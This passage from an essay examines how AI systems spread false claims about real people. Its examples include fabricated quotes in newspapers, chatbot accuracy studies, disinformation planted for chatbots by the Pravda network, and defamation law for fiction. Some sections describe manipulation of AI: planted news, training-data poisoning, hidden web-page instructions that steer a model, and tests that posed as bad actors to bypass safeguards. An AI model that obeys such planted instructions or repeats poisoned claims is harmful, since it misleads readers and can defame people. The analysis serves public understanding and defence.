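Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* gives the reporter's explanation. He said he was working from bed with a fever and tried to use an AI tool to extract Shambaugh's exact words. When the tool failed, he asked ChatGPT to help him understand why, and somehow ended up with a paraphrase that he mistook for the original. Humans wrote the article itself. Ars Technica took it down after two days, and its *Editor's Note* (2026) called the fabricated quotations "a serious failure of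 our standards". The reporter lost his job. The error happened even though Shambaugh's real words were on a public web page.

The New York Times case took longer to correct. On 14 April the paper quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats". A reader questioned the quotation on Bluesky the next day, according to Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*. The paper corrected it on 1 May, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. It replaced the quotation with one from a speech in which Poilievre had not used the word. In the editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the paper described the original remark as an AI-generated summary of his views that "A.I. rendered as a quotation".

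A fiction system that fetched the article during those 17 days would have received a false quotation from a reputable newspaper and could have copied it exactly. The error would have come from an earlier hallucination in somebody else's system. It wouldn't be planted news, because nobody published the remark to fool a machine.

Commercial websites that publish AI-written articles have less reason to correct anything. In *AI Hallucinated Me. If You Are a Writer, It May Hallucinate You*, Sableman (2026), a US media lawyer, describes finding an article through a Google Alert about a celebrity libel case. It attributed an invented quotation to him that misstated libel law. The source below the quotation was formatted as a link but had no address. The supposed author was called George in the byline and Richard in his own biography. Sableman's theory is that the article had a mistaken theme and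 the program made up an expert opinion to support it. The publisher removed the quotation after his law firm pursued it, help that most misquoted people don't have. The publisher left the rest of the article online and for a while attributed a second invented quotation to him.

### From involvement to guilt

Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, was a whistleblower in a foreign bribery scandal in the early 2000s. ChatGPT falsely named him as one of the guilty parties, an error that drew wide publicity in April 2023. Articles about a scandal mention the whistleblower and the culprits together, often in the same paragraph, so a model that relies on which words occur together has more evidence linking Hood to bribery than showing whether he committed it or reported it. The false claim about Lemley and trade secrets seems to have a similar cause.

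Small changes of wording can also turn an allegation into a statement of fact. ChatGPT reported that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", where its source had suggested that he lacked "preparation". Perplexity stated that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law neither prohibits nor permits it. Neither mistake accuses anyone of a crime, but the Czech one presents an unsettled legal position as definite, as a news report would if it changed "under investigation" to "guilty".

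Ellison's position is unsettled in the same way. "Auditors are reviewing a contract she signed" could become "Ellison is under investigation", then "Ellison is accused", with each version looking like a reasonable summary of the one before. Stories about audits usually end with somebody guilty, so asking a model for a scene makes this drift even more likely.

### Old news

In late May 2025, weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named him as the current pope when asked by one of the broadcasters. Copilot's answer then gave the date of his death.

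Sometimes the source itself is out of date. Copilot told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that Sweden had not yet joined NATO. It had accurately repeated a CBC article from 2023, but Sweden joined in 2024. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that assistants also often combine articles from different dates into one account. If a system fetched both the announcement of the Pellbrook audit and the report that cleared Ellison, it might take the suspicion from the first and the official-sounding detail from the second.

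Even a mistake about the order of events can be unfair to someone. A court quashed Peter Sullivan's murder conviction after he had spent more than 38 years in prison. ChatGPT wrote that the police reopened the investigation after his exoneration, but according to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began during his appeal. The BBC's evaluator called this "materially unfair to Merseyside Police", because the error makes the force look as if it waited for the court.

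### Jokes taken as reports

When the broadcaster Radio France asked Gemini whether Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini based its answer on "Charline Explodes the Facts", a satirical radio segment. It repeated one of the segment's lewd jokes as evidence, altered the wording of another line, and linked to an unrelated newspaper's video. Radio France's evaluator objected that the answer passed on false information in the broadcaster's name without mentioning that the source was comedy.

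The satire came from a national broadcaster, so a rule such as "use only reputable publishers" would not have excluded it, whereas satire from an unknown website might have looked suspicious. The word "facts" in the segment's title probably added to the confusion. A model working from a transcript also lacks the presenter's voice and the laughter, which help human listeners recognise the satire.

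### How often models get the news wrong

For the EBU study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of the four assistants in May and June 2025, using 30 questions chosen from those audiences had asked. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of fact from opinion. An answer had a "significant issue" if it could materially mislead the user.

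By that standard, 45% of the answers failed on at least one count. People usually repeat this figure, but it covers sourcing problems as well as false statements. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and much of that came from Gemini, which had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers. Each question asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have caused some of the bad citations. Accuracy problems, including inaccurate quotations, affected 20% of answers, and the rate for each of the four assistants was between 18% and 22%.

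The type of question mattered too. 47% of the answers about the number of deaths in the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Answers about fast-moving stories did badly, and those are the stories that live-news fiction uses.

These results are for old models, with the ChatGPT answers coming from GPT-4o, and the assistants were already improving. In the BBC's share of the tests, significant issues of any kind fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later. Inaccuracy fell less, from 31% to 25%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on it. Yet in July 2026 the EBU was still using its 2025 figures to campaign for stricter rules, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, 10% of respondents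 to an international survey were getting news from chatbots.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers newer models. In 2026 the charity's staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of them by hand. Many answers were reliable, and on the more sensitive civic questions no model repeated the main piece of misinformation. But the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or described rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. The daily testing also showed that a model could be right one day and wrong the next, which a single test can't detect.

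Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models guess. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer, out of all those it failed to answer correctly.

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so a rate of 50% wouldn't mean that half of its answers are false. If a model answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly, a 50% rate means that it gives 20 wrong answers and declines 20 times. At 5%, it would give two wrong answers and decline 38 times. A model can therefore answer many questions correctly and still be a poor choice for questions about an obscure councillor, if it tends to give a wrong answer when it should decline.

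There is no known rate of AI errors in published journalism. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of cases in the trade publication Press Gazette, shows what goes wrong. But it can include only the errors that somebody caught, and nobody knows how many articles AI helped to write.

### Why the rates don't carry over to fiction

The share of news-based stories that contain a significant error about a real person could be far higher or lower than the EBU's 20%.

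Length is one reason, since an assistant's answer may run to a few paragraphs, while a story can mention dozens of real details, such as job titles, dates and who was in the room. Suppose a story about Ellison contains 30 such details and the model has a 2% chance of getting each one wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 45%. Most such errors would be harmless, like the wrong day for a council meeting.

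A story also leaves less room for declining to answer. A model gets a low hallucination rate by admitting when it doesn't know, but most scenes would be spoiled if the narrator stopped to say that the auditors' findings are unavailable. A good writer can work around a missing fact, and a model might too, but the Artificial Analysis test doesn't measure that skill.

Some differences favour fiction. Bad citations were the biggest problem in the EBU study, but they hardly matter in a story that cites nothing. A producer can also put three good articles about Pellbrook in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to search for sources, a step that went wrong in some of the EBU's examples.

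The hardest problem is deciding what to count as an error. The EBU's journalists could count any false statement, because the users had asked for facts, but someone scoring a fictional story would first have to decide which of its false statements were supposed to be true.

### Whether a story can contain a hallucination

One could argue that false statements in requested fiction are not hallucinations, since a hallucination is something nobody asked for and a request for fiction asks for invention. Dostoevsky made no factual error when he had Raskolnikov kill a pawnbroker. A technical version of the argument is that a model produces invented dialogue and accurate dates by the same process of predicting words, so nothing in that process distinguishes a mistake from imagination.

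The technical point is right, but it applies equally to news answers, and nobody considers Copilot's answer about the pope a work of imagination. Whether a sentence is an error depends on how someone uses it. The AI-generated summary of Poilievre's views may have been fair, but it became a false statement when a newspaper printed it inside quotation marks. The same words spoken by a cartoon Poilievre in an obvious sketch would have been ordinary invented dialogue.

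In a story, too, some sentences describe events the writer made up, and others describe the real world in which those events take place. A novelist can put an invented family in wartime London, but if the war ends in 1943 and nothing else suggests an alternative history, readers will think the novelist got the date wrong. The experiments by Marsh and her colleagues worked because readers treat background information as a description of the real world.

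In version B, the user asked for the council news as a scene with no new facts. The model could invent the rain on the windows, and perhaps what Ellison muttered to her neighbour, but not a crime. "Mara Ellison had taken the money" is plot in version A, but in version B the user takes it as part of the news and sees the drama in how people react to it. The sentence is false, nobody asked for it, and it came from another Ellison's conviction. It is a hallucination in the same sense as Bing's summary of Jeffery Battle.

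One way to check is to imagine telling each user that the police never came. The user in version A already knows this, while the user in version B would want the scene changed and might ask what else was wrong.

This check works less well when the request is vague. Someone who asked for "a gripping story about the Pellbrook audit" might never have thought about which facts should stay fixed, and might decide to keep the arrest because it makes a good ending. The arrest then counts as requested invention, but the story could still contain a hallucination, such as a passing mention that Ellison has an earlier conviction, which again belongs to the other Ellison. The user wanted a gripping plot and had no reason to expect a false criminal record in the background. A reader who correctly guesses that the arrest is fiction might still believe the record is real, and even assume it was why somebody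 cast her as the villain.

A stronger objection is that readers differ in what they take to be background and what they take to be plot. People in Pellbrook know about the audit, while someone in another country might assume the town is invented. This is true, and it is a good reason to define hallucination by what the user requested, which is on record, and to treat what readers believe as a separate question. Version A, for example, contains no hallucination but could still convince many people in Pellbrook.

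It also means that measuring an error rate for live-news fiction would require listing the fixed facts before generating the story. For Ellison, the list would include her office, the audit and the absence of any accusation against her. Without that list, a scorer reading the finished story couldn't tell whether the arrest was a mistake or something the user had requested.

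## Planted news

In version C of the Ellison story, somebody planted a false report of her arrest on a fake local news site so that automated systems would repeat it. John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Moscow, created a real network of such sites. *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* (Sadeghi, 2024) reports that leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their answers and cited the sites as authorities.

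### News written for machines

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, published about 3.6 million articles in 2024 but has almost no visitors. One of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, compared with an estimated 14.4 million for the website of RT, the Russian state broadcaster. NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, examined the network in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) and concluded that its intended audience was AI systems rather than people.

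Low readership doesn't prove that, since many websites fail to find readers. Dougan told a meeting in Moscow that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI", but he had an incentive to boast. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues point out in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets. A fake site can also be meant for both audiences. Whoever invented Ellison's arrest might be just as pleased if a voter read about it directly.

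Poisoned training data differs from planted news because it changes the model itself. If someone gets false text into the material that developers train on, the model may repeat the falsehood without fetching anything. Planted news leaves the model unchanged, and the false claim disappears if the system fetches a different page. People use the term "LLM grooming" for both, which makes the debate harder to follow. In one of NewsGuard's examples, a chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, and NewsGuard published its audit the next month. That was too soon for a developer to have trained a model on the article and released it, so the chatbot presumably found the article by searching.

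A web page can also contain hidden instructions for the AI system that a human visitor may never see. Unlike planted news, which supplies a false claim, these instructions are meant to control what the model does with everything it has fetched. A page about the Pellbrook audit could include an instruction to make Ellison the villain even if every visible sentence on it were true.

### From the fake site to the story

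Suppose the fake report about Ellison appears on a Tuesday. No other outlet reports the arrest, because it didn't happen, and nobody has denied it, because Ellison and the police don't yet know about the report. On Wednesday a user asks for the week's council news as a short scene, and the software returns three pages: an old article about the audit, a notice about bin collections and the fake report of the arrest.

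The arrest is the newest item and the only one that tells a story. A system that turns news into drama will tend to pick items like that, and someone who makes up news can make it as dramatic as they like.

When a story is new, a system also has few other reports to check it against. During the conflict between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a false claim spread that flight data showed Chinese cargo planes taking military aid to Iran. Six days after the claim first appeared, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots about it, and six repeated it as fact. A fiction system may publish its story within an hour of such a claim appearing.

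Chatbots used to avoid some of these mistakes by refusing to answer. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025) reports that chatbots in NewsGuard's tests declined 31% of questions in August 2024 and none a year later, when they could search the web. Over the same period, false answers rose from 18% to 35% of all questions. Part of that rise came from answering every question, but the false share of answered questions also rose, from about 26% to 35%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that NewsGuard thought the problem was worse during breaking news and found that chatbots sometimes confused established publications with Russian imitations of them.

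The model then writes the scene. The fake article may have attributed the arrest to "police sources", but the story just shows the police at Ellison's door. Links and words like "reportedly" would spoil most scenes, so the model leaves them out, which removes the reader's easiest way of checking the claim.

Even a badly placed warning is better than none, and very few short stories include one. Meta AI, answering a question about Ukrainian soldiers in France, repeated a false claim and credited it to the magazine Le Point, which had never reported it. Pro-Russian websites had circulated a video imitating the magazine. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the answer's sixth paragraph, titled "Context & caveats", included a note that Meta AI could find no official confirmation.

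A resident who doubts the finished story might search for Ellison's name and "police". She would find the fake site, which would seem to confirm the story.

### The argument over the numbers

The main tests of planted news ask chatbots factual questions, so they provide only indirect evidence about fiction. For its March 2025 audit, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. For each claim, the testers asked a neutral question, asked a question that assumed the claim was true, and posed as a bad actor seeking misinformation, in some cases with instructions for bypassing the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% refuted it and the rest did neither. Only 56 answers linked to Pravda articles containing the falsehoods.

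A third of the prompts came from the pretend bad actor. When someone sets out to make a chatbot produce a falsehood, the result is closer to requested invention than to planted news. The overall figure doesn't show how many of the false answers came from those prompts, but they can't account for all of them. When NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's Truth Social app, which he had not done, six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact.

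Alyukov and colleagues got a much lower figure. On 22 April 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions each, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four (8%) linked to a Pravda site for any reason, but only four used such a link to support a falsehood.

The gap between 33% and 5% likely has several causes. Alyukov and colleagues asked plain yes-or-no questions and didn't pose as a bad actor. They also criticize NewsGuard for not releasing its full set of prompts and for mixing up claims that chatbots repeated with claims that chatbots flagged as disinformation. The second criticism seems too strong, because NewsGuard's scoring rules count a flagged claim as refuted. But the rules also count an answer as misinformation when it repeats the claim with only a caveat.

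Timing may matter too. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard's report, which had been public for weeks, so a chatbot searching the web in April could find those claims already refuted. This fits a spot check that UTS (2025), an Australian university, published that November, in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's claims and linked to fact-checkers.

The researchers also disagree about the cause. Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, which are topics that reliable sources have barely covered. If only Pravda has written about such a topic, a chatbot's search will return Pravda's articles. Three of their questions were about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers linked to Pravda. The other ten were mostly about obscure details, and about 11% of the answers linked to it.

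Data voids don't explain everything in the study. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers but never linked to Pravda. It may have used a source without citing it, or it may have hallucinated, which the researchers accept they can't rule out.

The two explanations are also compatible. An article in Riddle, a publication about Russia, argues that propaganda does best where there is little else to find, and *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the Pravda network does this, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not other outlets have covered the subject. That is a good argument about Pravda, but it is less comforting for Ellison, because Pellbrook is a data void most days of the year and anyone who wants to harm her has to fill only that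 one.

### How little it can take

The BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested this in 2026 with a harmless lie. He published an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists as competitive hot-dog eaters, put himself first, and cited a contest that never happened. The real colleagues on his list had agreed to be included. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers repeated the ranking as fact, he told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, the subject was easy to dominate because hardly anybody had ever searched for it.

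Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take the title with her own article, but the AI answer still named Germain as champion. Germain guesses that more pages supported his claim by then, including his BBC article, which repeated the claim to say it was untrue. If he is right, his debunking reinforced the false claim. One success and one failure can't show how often this works, but they show that planting a false claim about a named person doesn't require a network of sites or a government.

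### Newer tests

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated more than 28% of false claims in January 2026. In July, NPR and NewsGuard got more encouraging results when they asked six chatbots a neutral question and a leading one about each of 15 false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia or their allies. The chatbots refuted the claims about three-quarters of the time.

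NPR also compared chatbots with ordinary search, counting a failure only when nothing challenged the falsehood. Chatbots failed less often than the first page of search results, and the AI summaries above those results failed more often. Google objected that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context and that people rarely ask such questions. The second point fairly describes normal use, but a question about a councillor in Pellbrook would also be rare.

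Other evidence suggests that chatbots are no worse for people than search engines. The British government's AI Security Institute had people research political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine, and both groups' knowledge improved by almost exactly the same amount. But political issues have plenty of good coverage. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools present more inaccurate information when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

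Full Fact (2026) tested chatbots when reliable sources were scarcest. From February, its staff asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT neutral questions about circulating falsehoods just before publishing their own fact checks, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Some chatbots gave correct answers a few days later, often citing Full Fact, but models also made errors after the fact checks were out. The 39 is a count, not an error rate, and it covers more than planted news, since people probably made many of these falsehoods, including fake images and stories about royals falling out, for human audiences.

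For fiction, the delay may matter more than the count. A chatbot that gets a question wrong on Tuesday can give a better answer on Friday, but a story published on Tuesday stays the same unless somebody changes it.

None of these rates applies directly to version C. In all the tests, the question contained the false claim, which gave the chatbot something to check. The user in version C asked only for the council news, so nothing in the request would prompt the chatbot to check whether the arrest happened. But the fake report had to appear in the search results for a request that didn't mention it, and many planted stories probably never do.

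### Five sites, one source

A careful system might refuse to use an accusation unless several sites have reported it. Suppose it finds five reports of Ellison's arrest.

| Site | Where its report came from | Sources so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The owner made up the arrest | 1 |
| 2 | Copied from site 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Copied from site 2, with AI rewording | 1 |
| 4 | Translated from site 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Based on "several media reports", meaning sites 1 to 4 | 1 |

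The system has five pages, all from one source. If five reporters had independently checked with the police, each with a one-in-ten chance of wrongly reporting an arrest, the chance that all five were wrong would be one in 100,000. If only one reporter had checked and the other four sites had copied the report, it would be one in ten. Here nobody checked, so the chance of error is higher than one in ten.

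The Pravda network is a much larger example of what this table shows, because its sites only republish other people's material. One chatbot cited three articles from the same Pravda site to support the false Truth Social claim. Perplexity's account on X wrote that "multiple credible reports" confirmed the false story about Chinese planes.

Chatbots can sometimes trace copies to their origin. When NPR and NewsGuard asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT answered that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. But a story from a single source can still be true. If the real Pellbrook newspaper had an exclusive and four sites copied it, the count would be the same.

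### When the fiction becomes a source

Generated fiction can also enter the news supply without anyone planting it or meaning to deceive. For example, someone might publish the version A story, in which Ellison takes a bribe, with a clear fiction disclaimer. Another site copies the text without the disclaimer. A system that writes news articles fetches the copy and reports the bribe as fact, and the next fiction system finds what looks like an ordinary news report.

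Documented cases of this whole loop are hard to find, though parts of it have happened. Gemini mistook fiction for news when it used a Radio France comedy segment as evidence, but people wrote that segment. The nearest case with AI-generated material followed an attack on a train at Huntingdon in England. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* (2025) describes an AI-generated image of an injured man in a carriage. Grok's answers to users described the image as apparently genuine, and Google Lens labelled it, without evidence, as a still from a BBC report. A BBC credit would give another AI system good reason to treat the picture as real, but Full Fact's report doesn't cover whether that happened.

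False material can also reach a system through a more respectable site. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to Pravda sites among Wikipedia's sources and in Community Notes, the corrections that users of X add to each other's posts. A system whose operator blocked every known Pravda site could still fetch a Wikipedia page that cites one. Lawfare similarly argues that some Russian stories spread so widely that AI systems repeat them even though nobody targeted those systems.

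The lack of a complete case is only weak evidence that the loop is rare. To prove a case, an investigator would need records from every system in the chain, and those systems usually belong to different companies. Even the person who invented Ellison's bribe might not recognise it a month later in what looked like a news article, and might well conclude that they had guessed right.

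## When an invented scene counts as a factual claim about a real person

Suppose Pellbrook is an American town and Mara Ellison sues over version A, in which a user asked for a story where she takes a bribe. *Based on a (NOT) True Story* (Hervey and Lincenberg, 2024) explains what a person suing for defamation in California generally has to prove. Other states' rules are similar.

- The defendant made a false statement of fact.
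- The statement was "of and concerning" the plaintiff, which means that people would understand it to refer to her.
- The defendant communicated it to somebody else.
- It harmed her reputation.
- The defendant was at fault.

A private person may be able to prove fault by showing that the defendant was careless. Public figures, and public officials like Ellison who sue over their official conduct, have to show actual malice. This means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, with or without ill will.

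Several elements are easy to establish in version A. Ellison took no bribe, other people have read the story, and a bribery accusation harms a councillor's reputation. It is harder to establish that the story is about her in the legal sense and that it states a fact. Courts decide both questions by asking how a reasonable reader would understand the story. It therefore doesn't matter whether the invented bribe came from a user's request, a model's mistake or a fake news site, provided the audience sees the same thing.

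### Recognising the person

Paul Bindrim was a Californian psychologist who ran group therapy sessions in the nude. Gwen Davis Mitchell, a best-selling novelist, wanted to attend one. Bindrim refused to admit her if she meant to write about it, so she signed an agreement not to. Two months later she had a book contract with Doubleday and a $150,000 advance. In her novel *Touching*, a "Dr. Simon Herford" leads a nude therapy session. Goodale notes in *Stranger Than Fiction* (1980) that Herford is fat, with long white hair and sideburns, while Bindrim was clean-shaven with short hair.

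Bindrim had taped the real sessions, and the California Court of Appeal's opinion in *Bindrim v. Mitchell* (1979) sets part of the transcript beside the matching scene in the novel. In both, the therapist encourages a minister to bring his wife. Bindrim says on the tape that it would be a good idea, while Herford, the novel's therapist, tells the minister in obscene language to drag her there. Bindrim objected that he had never spoken like that. Several people who had taken part in or watched his sessions testified that they recognised him in the book. The trial judge told the jury that one such person, other than Bindrim and Mitchell, was enough. The jury found Mitchell and Doubleday liable for libel, and the appeals court agreed.

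California courts ask whether a reasonable person would understand the character to actually be the plaintiff, behaving as described. Filmsuits (2020) reproduces a later ruling that applied this test to *Zoot Suit*, a film in which a character called Bertha appears to have had sex in a car. Bertha Aguilar sued and lost. As FindLaw explains, the character was 13, Aguilar was an adult, and their experiences differed in many ways.

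The New York case over *Primary Colors* ended the same way. Readers knew that Joe Klein's novel was about Bill Clinton's 1992 campaign. In one scene a Harlem librarian, "Ms. Baum", comes out of the candidate's hotel bedroom trying to look respectable. Daria Carter-Clark, who worked at a Harlem library, said that people thought the character was her, and sued for $100 million. Murphy's *A Primary Concern* (2003) reports that a judge dismissed the case in October 2003. For the claim to succeed, the character had to be "so closely akin" to Carter-Clark that a reader who knew her "would have no difficulty linking the two", but their names, looks and jobs were too different. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2005.

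Mitchell changed her character's name and appearance too, but she kept an unusual kind of therapy and a conversation that had really taken place, and she lost. A rare combination of facts seems to identify someone better than a name does. In a 2018 New York case, a man sued over the trailer for a film that drew on his ex-wife's article about learning to drive. The trailer called the ex-husband Ted, but the court found the man identifiable because she had only one ex-husband, according to New York Appellate Digest. In another case, a psychiatrist named Allen sued over a "Dr. Allen" in a book. He was the only psychiatrist of that name in the Manhattan phone book, but he lost because he was otherwise so unlike the character, according to a New York opinion on a University of Oregon course page.

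Plaintiffs also face a harder test in New York than in California, and Bindrim might well have lost there. As Frankfurt Kurnit summarises the rule in *Springer v. Viking*, a claim fails if someone who knows the plaintiff could reasonably conclude that she is not the character, even if she inspired it.

A story can also identify people without describing any of them. Murphy discusses a 1952 case about a book that contained insults about the staff of a Dallas department store. The court let the 25 salesmen sue but not the 382 saleswomen, because a remark about so large a group doesn't refer to any particular person. If version A had accused "the whole Pellbrook council" and the council had nine members, each member might have a claim.

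### Taking the scene as fact

Michael Milkovich coached a high-school wrestling team in Ohio. After a brawl at a match in 1974, he testified at a hearing and later in court. A local sports columnist then wrote that anyone who had been at the match knew Milkovich had lied under oath. Ohio's highest court treated the column as opinion, partly because it ran on the sports page under a heading with the columnist's initials, "TD Says".

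In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a separate exemption for opinion in defamation law. Someone who says "In my opinion Jones is a liar" implies that he knows facts about Jones and can do as much damage as someone who says "Jones is a liar." The accusation that Milkovich had lied under oath could also be checked by comparing his testimony at a state athletic association hearing with his later testimony in court.

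The same ruling confirmed that a statement can't be defamatory if nobody could reasonably interpret it as "stating actual facts" about a person. The court drew this limit partly from *Hustler v. Falwell*, a case about a parody advertisement, and said that it protects "imaginative expression" as well as exaggeration. A court therefore considers how a reader would understand the whole piece, not only its labels. Adding "I think" doesn't protect a columnist, so labeling a believable accusation "a story" probably won't protect a fiction writer either.

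Kimerli Pring, a baton twirler and former Miss Wyoming, sued Penthouse over a fictional story about a baton-twirling Miss Wyoming whose sex act at the Miss America contest makes her coach levitate. A jury awarded Pring more than $26 million. In *Pring v. Penthouse* (1982), a federal appeals court overturned the entire award because the events were physically impossible and readers could only have taken them as fantasy.

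One of the three judges dissented. He argued that levitation is impossible but the sex act is not, so a reader could dismiss the levitation and still draw conclusions about Pring from the sex act. That seems a fair description of how people read. The majority's approach is easier to apply, but it offers little protection when a writer adds an impossible detail, such as a levitating coach, to a damaging story about a real person.

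Most fiction describes events that could happen, so courts look for other signs that readers would take a scene as fact. In the Fourth Circuit's *Middlebrooks v. Curtis Publishing Company* (1969), the Saturday Evening Post had listed the story under fiction, labelled it as fiction and illustrated it with cartoons. The court accepted that readers normally don't expect characters in such stories to be real people, but added that a fictional setting doesn't guarantee immunity.

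Genre can also signal whether a statement is a factual claim. In 2025 a court dismissed the rapper Drake's suit over a song in which Kendrick Lamar accused him of a serious crime. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Graham v. UMG Recordings, Inc* (2025), the court treated the accusation as opinion because it came in a "diss track", a song meant to insult a rival. This reasoning depends on listeners knowing the genre's conventions. AI courtroom dramas on YouTube are much newer than novels, so audiences have had less time to learn their conventions.

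### "This is a true story"

In the Netflix series *Baby Reindeer*, the comedian Richard Gadd plays a version of himself who is stalked by a woman called Martha. Fiona Harvey, who says Martha portrays her, sued Netflix in June 2024. In September 2024 a federal judge in California, Gary Klausner, refused to dismiss her defamation claim.

Hervey and Lincenberg describe the details the judge considered in deciding whether Martha could be identified as Harvey. Both are Scottish lawyers living in London, about 20 years older than Gadd's character. That description might fit plenty of people, but a newspaper had also reported an accusation that Harvey stalked a lawyer, and she had written to Gadd on social media, as Martha does in the series. Netflix argued that viewers would have to do research to connect the two. The judge thought this took little effort, and The A.V. Club's *Netflix still trying,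 failing to make its Baby Reindeer lawsuit go away* notes that internet users soon tracked Harvey down. Hervey, who advises studios, found this part of the ruling weak. I think it is stronger than he allows, because few people could match every detail at once.

One question in Fiona Harvey's lawsuit over Netflix's *Baby Reindeer* was whether the series states facts about her. Martha, the character allegedly based on Harvey, has two convictions, serves five years in prison and commits a sexual assault. Harvey has reportedly never been convicted of stalking, and Netflix executives later acknowledged that the real person had only been subject to a court order. The judge pointed to the "major differences between inappropriate touching and sexual assault", according to CNN (2024).

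The first episode of *Baby Reindeer* opens with "This is a true story", and each episode ends with a disclaimer that the series fictionalises events for dramatic purposes. MediaLawLetter's *Defamation Lawsuit against Baby Reindeer Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2025) reports that the opening line outweighed the disclaimer. The judge said the line was "inviting the audience to accept the statements as fact" (The Journal, 2024). Mondaq reports that Gadd told the court the series "is not intended to portray actual facts", but viewers had only the on-screen text to go by. His earlier stage play had used the more cautious "based on a true story". Hervey thinks the result would have been entirely different if Netflix had kept the disclaimer but left out the opening line.

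The ruling was preliminary, and no jury has decided whether Netflix defamed Harvey. The case stopped on 3 October 2024 while Netflix appealed (PacerMonitor, 2024). Two years later the appeals court ruled that it had no jurisdiction, and told Netflix to withdraw the appeal or explain why the court should hear it. Harvey filed a longer complaint in early November 2026, according to *‘Baby Reindeer’ Defamation Suit Reopens After Martha Inspiration Amends Complaint* (Patton, 2026). It alleges that Netflix knew the story was fictional and presented it as true, according to Law360's *Netflix Faces Revamped 'Baby Reindeer' Defamation Suit*. A jury trial is set for May 2027, according to C21Media's *US judge sets May trial date for $150m Baby Reindeer defamation case*.

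### The argument that fiction cannot defame anyone

Some lawyers think defamation suits over fiction should almost never succeed. Hilden (2009) argues this in *The Defamation Suit Based on a “CSI” Episode*, which discusses a suit by two Los Angeles estate agents, Scott and Melinda Tamkin. A property sale involving the Tamkins and a writer for the crime series *CSI* had fallen through. The writer's episode featured married estate agents called Scott and Melinda Tucker. Melinda dies, and Scott is a possible suspect. Early scripts and online summaries had used the name Tamkin.

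Hilden's argument takes the elements of defamation in turn, beginning with the claim that fiction makes no statements because its names don't refer to anything in the real world. That holds for Raskolnikov, but a name in fiction can still refer to a real person, even when the main character is invented. *The Queen's Gambit*, a Netflix drama about an invented chess player, contains a line saying that the real champion Nona Gaprindashvili had never played against men, though she had played dozens of them. Proskauer's *Motions Denied* describes how, in 2022, a court refused Netflix's request to dismiss her defamation claim.

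Hilden's argument that fiction can't be false depends on there being no real person to check it against. If the name refers to a real person, the fiction can be checked. Gaprindashvili's record could show whether she had played men, and police records could show whether anyone arrested Ellison.

Hilden's view implies that a fictional sentence is only ever about a character. This is the premise the *Bindrim* test rejects most directly. A writer may intend to describe only Simon Herford, but the court asks whom a reasonable reader would recognize in him. Marsh's experiments also showed that readers routinely draw conclusions about the world from stories.

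Hilden's last premise, about harm, is that fiction using a real name leaves at most a vague bad impression, while defamation law is for specific false statements that people believe. This is the strongest part of the argument. When Clark and Lewandowsky warned people that a man's confession was a deepfake, many still leaned towards thinking him guilty. If Ellison's neighbours know that her bribe is invented and trust her less anyway, she has suffered a real harm that defamation law probably can't remedy.

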